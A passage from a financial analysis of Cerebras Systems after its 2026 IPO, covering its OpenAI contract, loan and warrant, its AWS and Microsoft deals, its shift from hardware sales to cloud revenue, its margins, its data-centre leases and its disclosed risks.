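OpenAI can end all or part of the contract if Cerebras delivers late. The contract sets dates by which Cerebras must have certain amounts of capacity ready across a specified number of data centres. Cerebras warns in its prospectus that OpenAI can also terminate if the service falls far enough below the agreed standard.

These rights limit the protection Cerebras gets from the take-or-pay terms. OpenAI has to pay even if it has bought too much computing, but it may be able to withdraw if Cerebras can't get a building connected to the power grid in time. The $20 billion therefore depends on Cerebras's ability to build as well as OpenAI's ability to pay. Cerebras had limited experience of building on this scale, and it leases its data centres from other companies, whose construction work it doesn't control.

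If the contract is terminated, Cerebras may also have to repay the loan balance immediately, with interest, unless the cause was a serious breach by OpenAI that OpenAI failed to correct. OpenAI could also stop Cerebras from using any loan money left in the account. Other events can trigger the same rights. Cerebras could therefore lose its largest contract and owe up to $1 billion at the same time. It had already faced this combination of risks with G42.

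The IPO greatly reduced that danger. By the end of June 2026, Cerebras had $8.6 billion in cash and short-term investments, including some restricted cash. It could have repaid OpenAI and continued to operate, but it would still have had data centre leases and no obvious customer large enough to replace OpenAI.

### The warrant for 33 million shares

The warrant lets OpenAI buy 33,445,026 Cerebras shares at $0.00001 each, or about $334 in total. The shares are Class N, the non-voting class that Cerebras created for G42 in 2024. They vest in parts, and OpenAI can buy each part only once it has met that part's conditions. The table below lists those conditions and each part's value at the IPO price of $185 per share.

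| Condition | Shares | Value at $185 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI makes the loan (met in January 2026) | 4,459,337 | $0.8 billion |
| Cerebras's market value passes $40 billion, or OpenAI pays certain fees, whichever comes first | 5,574,171 | $1.0 billion |
| Agreed delivery dates for computing capacity, in several steps | 23,411,518 | $4.3 billion |
| Total | 33,445,026 | $6.2 billion |

OpenAI can earn the full amount only by buying all 2 gigawatts. It would then hold about 13% of Cerebras, counting the shares sold in the IPO but not employee stock options. Fidelity, the largest shareholder listed in Cerebras's prospectus, held 20.4 million shares.

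OpenAI could earn 30% of the warrant before Cerebras delivered any computing. It received the right to buy 4.5 million shares for making the loan. The $40 billion market value condition is based on the average share price over 30 days. With about 223 million shares outstanding after the IPO, the average had to reach about $180, slightly less than investors paid in the offering. The shares were at $201.01 on 5 June, according to BamSEC, so OpenAI had probably met the condition by the summer.

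When Cerebras issued the warrant, it seemed to cost less than the $6.2 billion value. That month, Cerebras bought back shares from employees at $36.23 each, which would have valued OpenAI's 33.4 million shares at $1.2 billion. Early in 2026, private investors paid $89.02 a share, which would value the same shares at $3.0 billion. The OpenAI contract probably explains much of this rise, so OpenAI's order also increased the value of the shares it stood to receive.

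Cerebras's existing shareholders still bear the full cost of the warrant. If OpenAI earns all its shares, it will have paid almost nothing for them, and the existing shareholders will own a smaller part of the company. Accounting rules treat the warrant as a kind of discount, so Cerebras subtracts its value from revenue over time.

### Customer, lender and prospective owner

OpenAI is both a customer and a prospective shareholder of Cerebras, the same conflict of interest that Argaam saw in G42. It is also a lender and can demand early repayment if the contract fails. Because OpenAI receives both shares and computing for the same money, investors can't easily work out what it pays for the computing alone.

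The loan makes the arrangement partly circular, because OpenAI's money pays for machines that OpenAI then rents. If Cerebras repays in computing, as much as $1 billion of its revenue will come from cancelling its debt to OpenAI. That revenue would reflect real use of the machines, but it would be weaker evidence that Cerebras can raise money and find buyers on its own.

Cerebras describes its dealings with OpenAI in the prospectus section on transactions with insiders and large shareholders. The company says it believes the terms are comparable to those between unrelated companies, but the contract is so large and unusual that there is little to compare it with.

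The arrangement also has advantages. Most of the warrant depends on computing capacity, so OpenAI gains if Cerebras grows and delivers on time. OpenAI also has reasons to be patient about a short delay that an ordinary bank would not have, because pushing Cerebras into financial trouble would endanger OpenAI's computing supply and the value of its Cerebras shares.

The warrant is also too small to explain why OpenAI placed the order. If the 23.4 million shares tied to deliveries vest evenly over 2 gigawatts, OpenAI earns about 11,700 shares for each megawatt. At $185 a share, those are worth about $2.2 million, or 8% of the average price of a megawatt. That is a useful discount, but a company that didn't need the computing would lose a lot of money buying it to get the shares. The share price would have to exceed about $2,300 for the shares to cover the whole cost. OpenAI's order is therefore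 better evidence of demand than the critics' argument implies.

The two companies' interests may not stay aligned, however. OpenAI can require Cerebras to register OpenAI's shares for resale so that it can sell them to the public. If it sells them all, it would remain a customer and lender but would no longer have a shareholder's stake in Cerebras's success. It would also keep its termination rights, which give it more influence over Cerebras than its non-voting shares do.

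### Delivery in 2026

OpenAI put a more capable model on Cerebras chips within months of Codex-Spark. In August 2026, Cerebras reported that its machines could run GPT-5.6 Sol at 750 tokens per second. It called Sol a frontier model, one of the most capable available, and described itself as a launch partner. This answers one doubt left by the February release, which was whether OpenAI would use the chips only for a cut-down model. Sol ran at least a quarter slower than Codex-Spark but could still write a 2,000-token change in under three seconds.

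Cerebras was slower to show that it could supply computing in bulk. It recorded $4.1 million in reimbursed data-centre costs in the first quarter of 2026 and $14.5 million in the second, after recording none in the first half of 2025. If most of these payments came from OpenAI, they suggest that deliveries had begun by March and were growing from a very low base.

Cloud revenue gives a rough upper limit on the capacity in service for OpenAI. Core revenue from cloud and other services was $127.7 million in the second quarter, equivalent to $511 million a year. If all of it had come from OpenAI at the contract's average price, it would have paid for about 57 to 77 megawatts. The true figure was probably lower because Cerebras had other cloud customers, though it could be higher if OpenAI pays less for the early tranches than for later ones. On this estimate, Cerebras was still far from completing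 the first 250 megawatts.

Cerebras was short of machines as well as buildings. According to MarketBeat, managers said on the first-quarter earnings call that Cerebras was renting capacity from other companies while it built its own data centres. In the second quarter, it also leased back some of its own systems from customers to meet demand for its cloud service. Webull, a share-trading platform, reports that this expensive capacity reduced the gross margin by about five percentage points. Cerebras expected relief in the fourth quarter, when its own sites were due to open.

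This shortage supports Cerebras's claims about demand, since customers wanted more fast inference than it could provide. But Cerebras had to borrow machines from its customers, so it had little spare capacity if a site opened late. It forecast core revenue of $214 million to $216 million for the third quarter, barely more than the second quarter's $210 million, so it apparently did not expect a large new tranche to start generating revenue over the summer.

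Cerebras disclosed in its prospectus that problems at data centres, including delayed openings, had already led to costs such as litigation, settlements, damages or penalties owed to customers. It did not name the customers. Under the OpenAI contract, a delay can lead to the loss of capacity orders as well as a penalty.

Cerebras worked on both shortages during 2026. It added production lines at three contract manufacturers, planned to increase manufacturing capacity more than tenfold over the year, and signed more data-centre leases. By August, it had more than 600 megawatts in service or under contract for delivery by the end of 2027. That total covers all its customers, and OpenAI alone is due 750 megawatts by the end of 2028. Cerebras therefore still had to find roughly 150 megawatts or more for OpenAI, plus capacity for its other customers.

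## Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller customers

The OpenAI contract gave Cerebras a large American customer, but it could also leave the company dependent on a new dominant buyer in place of the old one. Cerebras needed more large customers, or many small ones, to rely less on any single company. It signed a term sheet with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in March 2026 and an agreement with Microsoft in October. Both are hyperscalers, the largest cloud computing companies, and either could bring Cerebras's technology to thousands of businesses. Cerebras expected no revenue from either before 2027.

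### What Amazon agreed to

Amazon's term sheet with Cerebras was binding, though most terms in these preliminary outlines of a deal usually are not. It covered pricing, exclusivity, a minimum amount of capacity and an initial multi-year lease, and left the remaining terms for a definitive agreement. Cerebras said in its prospectus that AWS would become the first hyperscaler to put Cerebras machines in its own data centres.

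The location matters because Cerebras was short of data center space, and AWS already has sites and power. Feldman told analysts in June that "the constraint is data centers," according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Investors could work out how much the deal is worth from the minimum capacity, but Cerebras has kept it private. When an analyst asked on the same call whether the agreement covered tens of megawatts, hundreds or a gigawatt, Feldman declined to answer.

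The exclusivity probably covers only the system that combines Cerebras machines with Amazon's own chips. When Amazon (2026) announced the partnership, it said this system would be available only through Amazon Bedrock, the service through which AWS customers use AI models. Cerebras has since agreed to build a similar system with AMD and has signed deals with Oracle and Microsoft, so it evidently remained free to work with other chipmakers and clouds. Feldman said in August that Cerebras and Amazon might later install even their combined system outside Amazon's data centres, according to Zhitong Finance's *Cerebras Systems (CBRS.US) Q2 Conference Call*.

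### A warrant with a real price

Cerebras also gave Amazon a warrant for 2,696,678 shares at $100 each. OpenAI and G42 can buy their warrant shares for almost nothing, but Amazon would pay about $270 million for all its shares. Private investors had most recently paid $89.02 a share, early in 2026, so Amazon would profit only if the shares rose more than about 12% above that price.

At the IPO price of $185, Amazon would gain $85 a share, or about $229 million in total. OpenAI's warrant was worth $6.2 billion at the same price. Amazon's shares would amount to a little over 1% of Cerebras, too little to give it much influence as an owner.

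Customers earn most of Cerebras's warrants through purchases, and Amazon's probably vests the same way, as AWS takes and pays for capacity. If so, it works as a rebate that grows with the share price and disappears if the price falls below $100. In the third quarter of 2026, Cerebras deducted $36.4 million from revenue for all its customer warrants, leaving reported revenue of $210.8 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026). Amazon's warrant probably accounted for little or none of the deduction, because the AWS service had not yet started.

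### How the two companies' chips share the work

A language model answers a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes the whole prompt, including any attached documents or code. The chip has all of the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can process many at once. This takes a lot of calculation but only moderate memory speed.

In the second stage, decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Decode takes relatively little calculation but needs fast memory, which is the Wafer-Scale Engine's strength. It usually accounts for most of the waiting time.

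The AWS system gives each stage to a different chip, an approach called disaggregated inference. When a request arrives through Bedrock, servers with Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, carry out the prefill and produce the intermediate results the model needs to continue from the prompt. Amazon's high-speed network carries these results to a CS-3, a machine about the size of a mini-fridge (SiliconANGLE, 2026), which generates the answer.

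The main benefit is that each CS-3 can serve more people. Cerebras (2026) reported in August that its system with AMD raised throughput, the total number of tokens a machine produces for all its users, by up to five times without losing speed. It expects the same gain on Bedrock. This could reduce the biggest drawback of Cerebras's machines, the high cost of each token. That cost won't fall fivefold, because the chips that handle prefill add to it. The fivefold figure is Cerebras's own, reported before either system had entered commercial service.

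Splitting the work can waste hardware, because the owner has to decide in advance how many chips of each kind to buy. If users start sending long documents and asking for one-line summaries, the Trainium servers may be overloaded while the CS-3s sit idle. Cerebras's managers acknowledged this problem on the June call and argued that the design therefore best suits hyperscalers, which have enough traffic to send each request to the most suitable machines. They also said it was too early to know how the system's value would divide between Trainium and Cerebras.

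Amazon can sell inference without Cerebras, which gives it a strong position in that division. OpenAI has committed to 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity through AWS, more than two and a half times the capacity it has firmly ordered from Cerebras. Cerebras gives AWS a faster option for some customers, while Amazon continues to build its business around its own chip.

### A launch that slipped into 2027

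When Amazon announced the partnership on 13 March 2026, it expected to launch the combined system within "the next couple of months". It also planned to offer open-source models and its own Nova models on Cerebras hardware later that year.

On 23 June, Feldman told analysts that the companies had completed the definitive agreement that week. He said it would start their technical collaboration and preparations for installation in AWS data centres, and he expected it to affect Cerebras's results in 2027. In August, Cerebras said the system would reach Bedrock in the first quarter of 2027, about eight to ten months later than Amazon had first suggested.

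The agreement also added nothing to Cerebras's reported backlog at first. According to Zhitong Finance's account of the August earnings call, Feldman stressed that the $25.4 billion total for 30 June included nothing from AWS or any other hyperscaler, although the definitive agreement was already in place. Amazon may not have committed to a firm amount by then. Alternatively, if AWS is leasing the machines, even a firm commitment could be missing from the backlog, because American accounting rules exclude lease income from remaining performance obligations.

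Outside estimates of the deal's size are therefore little more than guesses. On the August call, a UBS analyst suggested that AWS might bring in $1 billion or more in 2027. Feldman agreed that AWS would account for a growing share of revenue but did not endorse the figure. Cerebras expected its first revenue from hyperscalers around the middle of 2027, with larger amounts from 2028, so AWS would have to bring in the $1 billion within about six months.

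### The Microsoft agreement

Cerebras announced the Microsoft agreement on 12 November 2026 with its third-quarter results, and its shares rose about 17% in late trading. The companies had signed it in October, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Core Revenue Beats Forecasts as Microsoft Deal Could Add 2027 Sales* (2026). Feldman said he believed revenue would begin to appear in the first quarter of 2027, earlier than the mid-2027 start he had given in August for hyperscalers.

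Cerebras disclosed little else about the Microsoft deal. ServerNews' *Microsoft стала третьим клиентом-гиперскейлером Cerebras* (2026) counts Microsoft as the third hyperscaler to choose Cerebras, after AWS and Oracle, and reports that Feldman promised details in 2027. International Business Times' *Cerebras Stock Surges After Microsoft Deal* (2026) calls it a cloud deal. That could mean that Microsoft will rent computing from Cerebras, which would then need more of the data-centre space it already lacked, or that Microsoft will buy machines for its own cloud, in which case Cerebras could record much of the revenue on delivery.

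Wheatley (2026), in *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, points out that the backlog had risen only from about $25 billion to $26 billion, which did little to ease concerns that the new deals were small. This rise is weak evidence about the size of Microsoft's order, because the $26 billion was the backlog at the end of September and Microsoft signed in October.

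The backlog is a better guide to the contracts Cerebras signed over the summer. It rose by about $0.7 billion, from $25.4 billion to $26.1 billion, even though earning revenue from existing contracts reduces it. If all of the quarter's $210.8 million in revenue came out of the backlog, Cerebras added about $0.9 billion in new commitments. That would be more than its 2025 revenue of $510 million but far less than its contract with OpenAI.

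Microsoft already had links to Cerebras, having invested in G42 and listed Cerebras's inference service on its online marketplace. In June, an analyst who had noticed Cerebras at Microsoft's developer conference asked Feldman whether another partner was coming. Feldman replied only that Cerebras saw an opportunity to handle decode for companies that own GPUs. Microsoft has many GPUs, so the agreement may involve a system like the one planned for AWS, but neither Microsoft nor Cerebras has confirmed this.

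### Start-ups, enterprises and marketplaces

Cerebras's other customers range from software start-ups to drug companies. Many build tools that need several model responses in a row, so short delays add up. These customers include the coding companies Cognition and Lovable; AlphaSense, which helps analysts search financial documents; the payments company Block; the design software company Figma; and the drugmaker GSK. The security company CrowdStrike uses Cerebras to inspect businesses' network traffic with language models, which is practical only if the checks don't noticeably slow the traffic.

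AI laboratories are another group of customers. Amazon's March announcement lists the French developer Mistral among Cerebras's users. The prospectus mentions national laboratories and defence organisations among the customers that buy machines for their own premises.

Developers can also reach Cerebras through other companies' services, including AWS Marketplace, Microsoft Marketplace, IBM's watsonx, Vercel, OpenRouter and Hugging Face. These services let Cerebras cheaply find customers it could not afford to approach one by one. But developers who pay by the token can easily leave, so this revenue is less secure than revenue from reserved capacity. A marketplace listing is also a much smaller commitment than the AWS term sheet. Microsoft's marketplace carried Cerebras's service months before Microsoft signed its own agreement.

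In the prospectus, "customer" means an organisation that ultimately uses the technology when the business is being described, but one that Cerebras invoices directly in the audited accounts. If 50 companies bought Cerebras computing through one reseller that paid the bills, there would be 50 customers under the first definition and one under the second. Readers therefore can't use the long list of names in the business description to judge the customer concentration in the accounts. The prospectus also mentions some companies only to illustrate demand. For example, it cites the growth of Anthropic's Claude Code but doesn't list Anthropic as a customer.

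### What the 80% figure measures

Cerebras's prospectus offers one figure as evidence that customers buy more after trying its products. Its top ten customers by 2025 revenue increased their combined spending by about 80% "within 12 months of their initial purchase". This supports the claim that Cerebras's largest customers as a group bought more, but doesn't show that a typical customer did.

Cerebras chose the ten customers by how much revenue they brought in during 2025, so the list leaves out any customer that tried the machines and left or kept buying small amounts. Choosing the largest customers at the end of a period and then measuring their earlier growth will almost always give a favourable result.

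The total also doesn't show how spending differed among the ten customers. MBZUAI and G42 supplied 86% of revenue in 2025, so the other eight together supplied at most 14%. Combined spending can rise by 83% with growth from only one customer, for example if that customer goes from $100 million to $190 million while the other nine stay at $1 million each.

The 12 months begin with each customer's first purchase, so they fall in different years for different customers, and the figure is a poor measure of growth in 2025. Revenue from G42, for example, fell by half that year, but the calculation would still include any growth in G42's first year as a customer.

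"Spend" is also vague, since it could mean revenue, payments or the value of signed contracts. If it means the running total of a customer's purchases, it can only go up. A customer that bought $10 million of computing and then another $8 million within a year would show an 80% increase, although its second order was smaller.

Investors could learn more from net revenue retention, a common measure among software companies. It compares what all of a company's customers from a year earlier spent then with what they spend now, counting those that left as zero. Cerebras would also need to give the figure without its two largest customers, since they could otherwise determine the result.

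### Revenue by late 2026

Of Amazon, Microsoft and the smaller customers, only the smaller customers had clearly brought in revenue from Cerebras's computing by late 2026. In 2025, customers other than MBZUAI and G42 supplied about 14% of revenue, or $71 million. In 2024, customers other than G42 supplied about $44 million, which may have included some revenue from MBZUAI. The smaller customers' spending therefore grew by roughly 60% or more in 2025, which is better evidence of wider demand than the top-ten figure.

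Their revenue in 2026 is harder to estimate because Cerebras reports it together with OpenAI's. At the 2025 rate, they would have supplied about $18 million a quarter, or 8% of reported revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The actual figure was probably higher, since Cerebras kept signing contracts. Zhitong Finance reports six deals "worth over $30 million" in the second quarter, but it is unclear whether each was worth that much or all six together. If each was, the deals would mean at least $180 million in new business, more than twice what the whole group spent in 2025.

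In April, TechInsights concluded in *Cerebras S-1, Episode Two* (2026) that Cerebras had still not addressed its customer concentration, despite the deals with OpenAI and AWS. By November, Cerebras had added Oracle and Microsoft as customers, but the revenue it expected from AWS and Microsoft was still at least a quarter away.

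## The shift from selling machines to renting out computing

While Cerebras waited for revenue from Amazon and Microsoft, the rest of its business shifted from hardware to cloud services. In the third quarter of 2026, cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St., or about 67% of revenue, up from 29% a year earlier. Hardware brought in $68.9 million, and its share fell from 71% to about 33%. Almost all of the shift came after December 2025, when the accounts in the April S-1 end.

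### The mix when Cerebras refiled

Cerebras still earned most of its revenue from selling machines when it refiled. Hardware supplied 70.3% of revenue in 2025, down from 73.0% in 2024, according to its prospectus. Revenue from cloud and other services nearly doubled, from $78.3 million to $151.6 million, but hardware revenue also grew by 69%, from $212.0 million to $358.4 million, mainly because MBZUAI bought machines for its own premises.

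In its first S-1, filed in 2024, Cerebras divided revenue into hardware and services, and services made up 24% in the first half of that year. The 2026 prospectus calls the second category "cloud and other services", which accounts for $32.1 million of the $136.4 million in revenue for the same six months, also 24%. Cerebras therefore seems to have renamed the category without moving any revenue into it.

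Much of that revenue came from services other than renting out computing. The category includes software support agreements of one to five years, fees for running machines in customers' own data centres, and custom model-building. Cerebras attributes its growth in 2025 mainly to support for machines it had sold to G42 and MBZUAI, and to rising demand for cloud inference in the second half of the year.

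The prospectus doesn't divide the $151.6 million of 2025 revenue from cloud and other services between cloud computing and support. But based on customers' shares of total revenue, all customers other than G42 and MBZUAI spent about $71 million that year. Even if those customers bought no hardware, about $80 million of the cloud and other services revenue, or 53%, must have come from G42 and MBZUAI. Some of that may have been for rented computing, since Cerebras expected both to buy cloud capacity. Still, counting the whole $151.6 million as sales to a new group of cloud customers would greatly overstate that group's spending.

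By 2026, Cerebras's description of itself had shifted further toward renting out computing than its revenue had. In the June 2024 draft, Cerebras wrote that customers used its supercomputers "to train industry-leading models". In the 2026 prospectus, its founders presented it as one of the first chip companies with a cloud business.

### How the mix changed in 2026

The table below combines the quarterly figures in the prospectus with the company's 2026 results. The first-quarter figures come from the results Cerebras (2026) published in June, and the second-quarter figures from those it published in August. The third-quarter gross margin comes from *Cerebras Systems第三财季核心营收为2.309亿美元 高于预估* (2026), a brief from the Chinese business news service 第一财经.

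| Period | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Cloud and other services as share of revenue | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, full year | $212.0 million | $78.3 million | 27% | 42.3% |
| First quarter of 2025 | $69.7 million | $29.8 million | 30% | 41.8% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $70.3 million | $33.0 million | 32% | 31.1% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $96.8 million | $38.9 million | 29% | 40.6% |
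| Fourth quarter of 2025 | $121.7 million | $49.8 million | 29% | 41.0% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $110.6 million | $82.8 million | 43% | 44.6% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $54.1 million | $126.0 million | 70% | 14.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68.9 million | $141.9 million | 67% | about 20% |

Revenue from cloud and other services grew by two-thirds in the first quarter of 2026, when OpenAI released Codex-Spark. It overtook hardware revenue in the second quarter, partly because hardware revenue fell by half, and made up 60% of total revenue over the first nine months of the year. In June, analysts forecast on average that revenue from cloud and other services would more than triple over the year, according to S&P Global (2026).

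Cerebras was short of machines for its own cloud, where it was probably installing many of those it built. Between December and June, the value of its property and equipment rose from $437.4 million to $986.8 million, while its inventories fell by half. The drop in hardware sales therefore doesn't necessarily mean that customers lost interest in buying machines.

The mix could also move back towards hardware. Cerebras warned in its prospectus that the mix would depend partly on how OpenAI chose to take delivery of its capacity. If OpenAI took some of that capacity as machines, the same contract could produce hardware revenue, changing the mix without any change in demand.

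### When Cerebras records revenue

Cerebras records hardware revenue all at once, on delivery or acceptance, but records rental revenue gradually. Customers who reserve capacity usually sign take-or-pay contracts, and Cerebras records that revenue over the term of the service. When customers pay by the token, Cerebras records revenue as they use the service. Some pay for a bundle of tokens in advance, and Cerebras records that revenue as they use the tokens. It records revenue from support agreements evenly over their term.

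Suppose a customer spends $12 million. If it buys machines and Cerebras delivers them in March, Cerebras records all $12 million as first-quarter revenue. If it instead reserves computing for three years at $4 million a year, Cerebras records $1 million a quarter. A company that moves from sales to rentals can therefore report slower revenue growth at first, even if its customers commit just as much money.

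Some contracts cover both a machine and several years of support. Cerebras has to divide the price between them according to what each would sell for separately. It has sold few of them separately, so it may have to estimate those prices from cost plus an expected profit. The split between hardware and services revenue therefore depends partly on management's judgement, though this is unlikely to explain a swing as large as the one in 2026.

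### Contra-revenue, pass-through costs and core revenue

From the first quarter of 2026, customer warrants lowered Cerebras's reported revenue and reimbursed data-centre costs raised it. The deduction for warrants, called contra-revenue, doesn't reduce the amount the customer pays.

The reimbursed (pass-through) costs add almost equally to revenue and expenses. In the second quarter of 2026, Cerebras recorded $14.5 million in reimbursements against $14.1 million in costs, a margin of about 3%.

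Core revenue removes both effects. Suppose a customer pays $100 for computing that costs Cerebras $60 to provide. The customer also reimburses $5 of data-centre costs, and Cerebras deducts $10 for its warrants:

- Core revenue is $100 and core costs are $60, so the core gross margin is 40%.
- Reported revenue is $95, which is $100 plus $5 minus $10. Reported costs are $65, so gross profit is $30 and the gross margin is about 32%.

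The customer pays $105 in cash under either measure.

The same calculation applies to the third quarter of 2026, when core revenue was $230.9 million and reported revenue was $210.8 million. Adding back the $36.4 million warrant deduction brings reported revenue to $247.2 million, $16.3 million above core revenue. The difference must be reimbursed data-centre costs, the only other item that separates the two measures, and it is consistent with the rise in reimbursements over the first half of the year.

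第一财经 also reports core hardware revenue of $86.0 million for the quarter, which allows an estimate of the adjustments for each category. The table is based on the assumption that all the reimbursements belong to cloud and other services, as they did in the first half of the year.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Hardware | Cloud and other services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported revenue | $68.9 million | $141.9 million | $210.8 million |
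| Add back the warrant deduction | $17.1 million | $19.3 million | $36.4 million |
| Subtract reimbursed costs | none | $16.3 million | $16.3 million |
| Core revenue | $86.0 million | $144.9 million | $230.9 million |

Hardware revenue held up better in 2026 than it appears in the reported figures, because the warrant deduction is large relative to hardware revenue. In the second quarter, reported hardware revenue was 23% lower than a year earlier, but core hardware revenue, which excludes the deduction, was 17% higher. Cerebras deducted $28.0 million from hardware revenue that quarter, possibly for warrants issued to G42, which had also bought machines. Cloud and other services supplied about 61% of core revenue in the second quarter and 63% in the third, so the shift was real but smaller than in the reported figures.

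Cerebras argues that the warrant deduction involves no cash, depends on share valuations and doesn't reflect its prices or the volume of its business. Core revenue is the better measure of how much computing and hardware customers are paying for. But a customer that receives valuable shares may accept a higher price in return, and core revenue leaves out what those shares cost existing shareholders. Core revenue can also be lower than reported revenue. In the first quarter of 2026 it was $191.3 million, compared with $193.4 million reported, because reimbursements exceeded the warrant deduction.

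Cerebras will continue to deduct customer warrants from its revenue for years. At the end of June 2026 it had $1.13 billion in warrants on its balance sheet still to be deducted, up from $152 million six months earlier. It classified $168 million as current, which implies deductions of about $42 million a quarter over the following year.

### Why the gross margin fell

Cerebras's gross margin fell from 42.3% in 2024 to 39.0% in 2025, which the company attributes mainly to data-centre costs for inference. The decline came from cloud and other services, where the margin fell from 61% to 30%, while the hardware margin rose from 35% to 43%. Gross profit on these services fell from $48.1 million to $45.4 million, even though their revenue nearly doubled.

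Those costs came before the revenue. In the second quarter of 2025, the cost of cloud and other services rose by $15.1 million to $24.6 million, while revenue rose by only $3.2 million. The margin on these services fell from 68% to 26% in three months. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue rose by $33.0 million and costs by only $2.8 million, which raised the margin from 21% to 49%. A data centre costs nearly as much to run half empty as full, so profits depend heavily on how quickly customers fill it.

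The much steeper fall in the second quarter of 2026 had different causes. The reported gross margin was 14.2%, but the core gross margin was 40.6%. The warrant deduction accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between reported and core gross profit. Most of the rest was employees' stock-based pay, which jumped that quarter because many of their awards depended on the IPO. These two items also largely explain why the reported hardware margin was only 1.8%, compared with a core hardware margin of 38.8%.

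Data-centre costs contributed too, as seen in the core margin, which excludes warrants and employee shares. This margin was 46.5% in the first quarter. *Cerebras stock falls as a building shortage bites* (Dina, 2026) reported that in June the company warned it would fall to between 36% and 38% because of the shortage of space. The actual margin was higher than forecast, even though Cerebras rented expensive capacity from other companies. The company had also warned in its prospectus of start-up costs from bringing capacity into service quickly.

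In the third quarter the reported margin was about 20%, far below the 35.7% that analysts expected. Without the deduction for warrants and the addition for reimbursements, it would have been about 34%, before any adjustment for employee shares. Data-centre costs and weaker hardware margins probably explain much of the remaining gap from the 40.6% of a year earlier. *发布利好，英伟达竞争对手，盘后暴涨超18%* (2026), an article in the Chinese financial newspaper 证券时报, reports that the hardware margin was under pressure while the margin on cloud and other services improved greatly. The services margin had started from a low base of 16% in the third quarter of 2025.

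In the second quarter of 2026, the core gross margin was 41.8% on cloud and other services, slightly higher than on hardware, so the fall in the overall margin doesn't mean that renting out computing is less profitable than selling machines. Rentals hurt margins mainly when Cerebras pays for space before it can use it, or rents someone else's space at a high price.

### A shortage of buildings

Dina reports that Feldman called it "a grand irony" that after so much invention in chips, "buildings are the limiting factor". AI data centres need cooling, backup generators and large supplies of power, and they take much longer to build than the machines inside them.

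Chip supply was less of a constraint in 2026. Cerebras said in August that it had secured the wafers it needed from TSMC. Its design also doesn't use high-bandwidth memory, the packaging method that joins this memory to a processor, or TSMC's 3-nanometre production lines, all of which other AI chipmakers were competing for. This is an advantage over GPU makers, but Cerebras still needs somewhere to put the machines before it can earn rental revenue from them.

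By November Cerebras had secured 700 megawatts of data-centre capacity for delivery by the end of 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St., up from just over 600 megawatts in August. Its cloud revenue suggests that only a small part of this was in service.

### What Cerebras has committed to pay

At the end of 2025, Cerebras owed $318.9 million in fixed lease payments for data centres and offices, including $66.3 million due within a year. Its lease liability, the present value of such payments, rose from $262 million at the end of 2025 to $569 million at the end of June 2026. The June figure understates its commitments because it excludes sites still under construction. Under American accounting rules, a lease is added to the balance sheet only when the landlord makes the space available.

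Cerebras also has to buy or build the equipment for its cloud. It spent $23.4 million on property and equipment in 2024 and $382.7 million in 2025, mainly on cloud systems. In the first half of 2026 it spent $548.9 million. It spent $416.9 million of that in the second quarter, more than in all of 2025.

In April 2026 the company also arranged a bank credit facility of up to $850 million, which Cerebras (2026) said would help it expand its data-centre capacity. Before the IPO it could use only $250 million of this, and only for letters of credit to landlords and developers. A letter of credit is a bank's promise to pay if the tenant doesn't. Landlords evidently wanted protection in case a young company defaulted on a long lease.

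### Long leases and shorter contracts

Cerebras rents buildings for longer than some of its customers rent computing. It describes its data-centre leases as long term. At the rate due in 2026, it would take nearly five years to pay the rent it was committed to at the end of 2025. This is a rough estimate because rents change as sites open and the total includes offices. OpenAI's commitments run for three or four years unless it extends them, and customers who pay by the token make no commitment unless they buy tokens in advance.

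If Cerebras signed a ten-year lease to serve a four-year contract, it would have to find customers for the remaining six years at the market price at that time. It might also need new machines, because those installed in 2026 could be outdated by 2030. The company planned to present the CS-5, two generations after the CS-3, in 2027. OpenAI's reimbursements cover some data-centre costs, but presumably only while OpenAI is renting the capacity.

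Whether a long lease helps or hurts Cerebras depends as much on the supply of data centres as on demand for its chips. If data-centre space is still scarce in 2030, a company that locked in its rent in 2026 will have cheaper space than its competitors and should have little trouble finding customers. If builders have caught up by then, Cerebras could be paying above-market rent for buildings it can't fill.

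### Steadier revenue, higher fixed costs

In their letter to investors, the founders describe rental revenue as recurring and hardware revenue as "lumpier". The quarterly figures support this description. Cloud and other services revenue grew in every quarter from the third quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2026, while hardware revenue fell by 51%, or 26% in core terms, in one quarter of 2026. Take-or-pay contracts also let Cerebras predict a good part of its revenue once the capacity is in service.

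But nine quarters of growth during a boom in AI spending don't show what would happen in a downturn. The figures also combine revenue from reserved capacity with less secure revenue from customers who pay by the token. Cerebras reports that many customers start with on-demand use and move to reserved capacity as their needs grow, which should make the revenue more secure. However, the prospectus doesn't state how much revenue comes from each.

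Renting out computing also requires Cerebras to spend more money up front. In 2024 customers paid for many machines in advance. Their deposits rose by $640.3 million, and Cerebras's operations generated $452.0 million in cash on revenue of $290.3 million. In the first half of 2026 its operations used $47.5 million in cash, and the total outflow, including spending on property and equipment, was nearly $600 million. Some customers still paid early for services, and OpenAI's loan covered part of the cost, but Cerebras now had to finance much more of its own growth.

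Cerebras could afford to do so in 2026 because its IPO raised $6.4 billion before fees, including the extra shares the banks bought. The higher fixed costs will last longer than the spending on construction. Depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of equipment and other assets over their useful lives, rose from $9.3 million in the first half of 2025 to $42.6 million in the first half of 2026. A company that sells machines can build fewer the year after it loses a customer, but if Cerebras lost a customer that rents computing, it would still owe rent on the buildings and would already have paid for the machines inside them.

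## The risks disclosed in 2024 and in 2026

In the "Risk Factors" section of its May 2026 prospectus, Cerebras warned investors about the fixed costs of renting out computing. The same section of its September 2024 S-1 has much of the same wording. The differences between the two show how the company's new contracts changed the risks to shareholders.

### Why companies list so many risks

SEC rules require a company selling shares to the public to describe the material factors that make those shares speculative or risky, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue the company, its directors and the underwriting banks if the registration statement contains a false statement or leaves out something important, but they have a much weaker case if the company warned them of the risk. Lawyers therefore tend to list remote risks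 along with likely ones, and companies don't have to estimate how probable any of them is.

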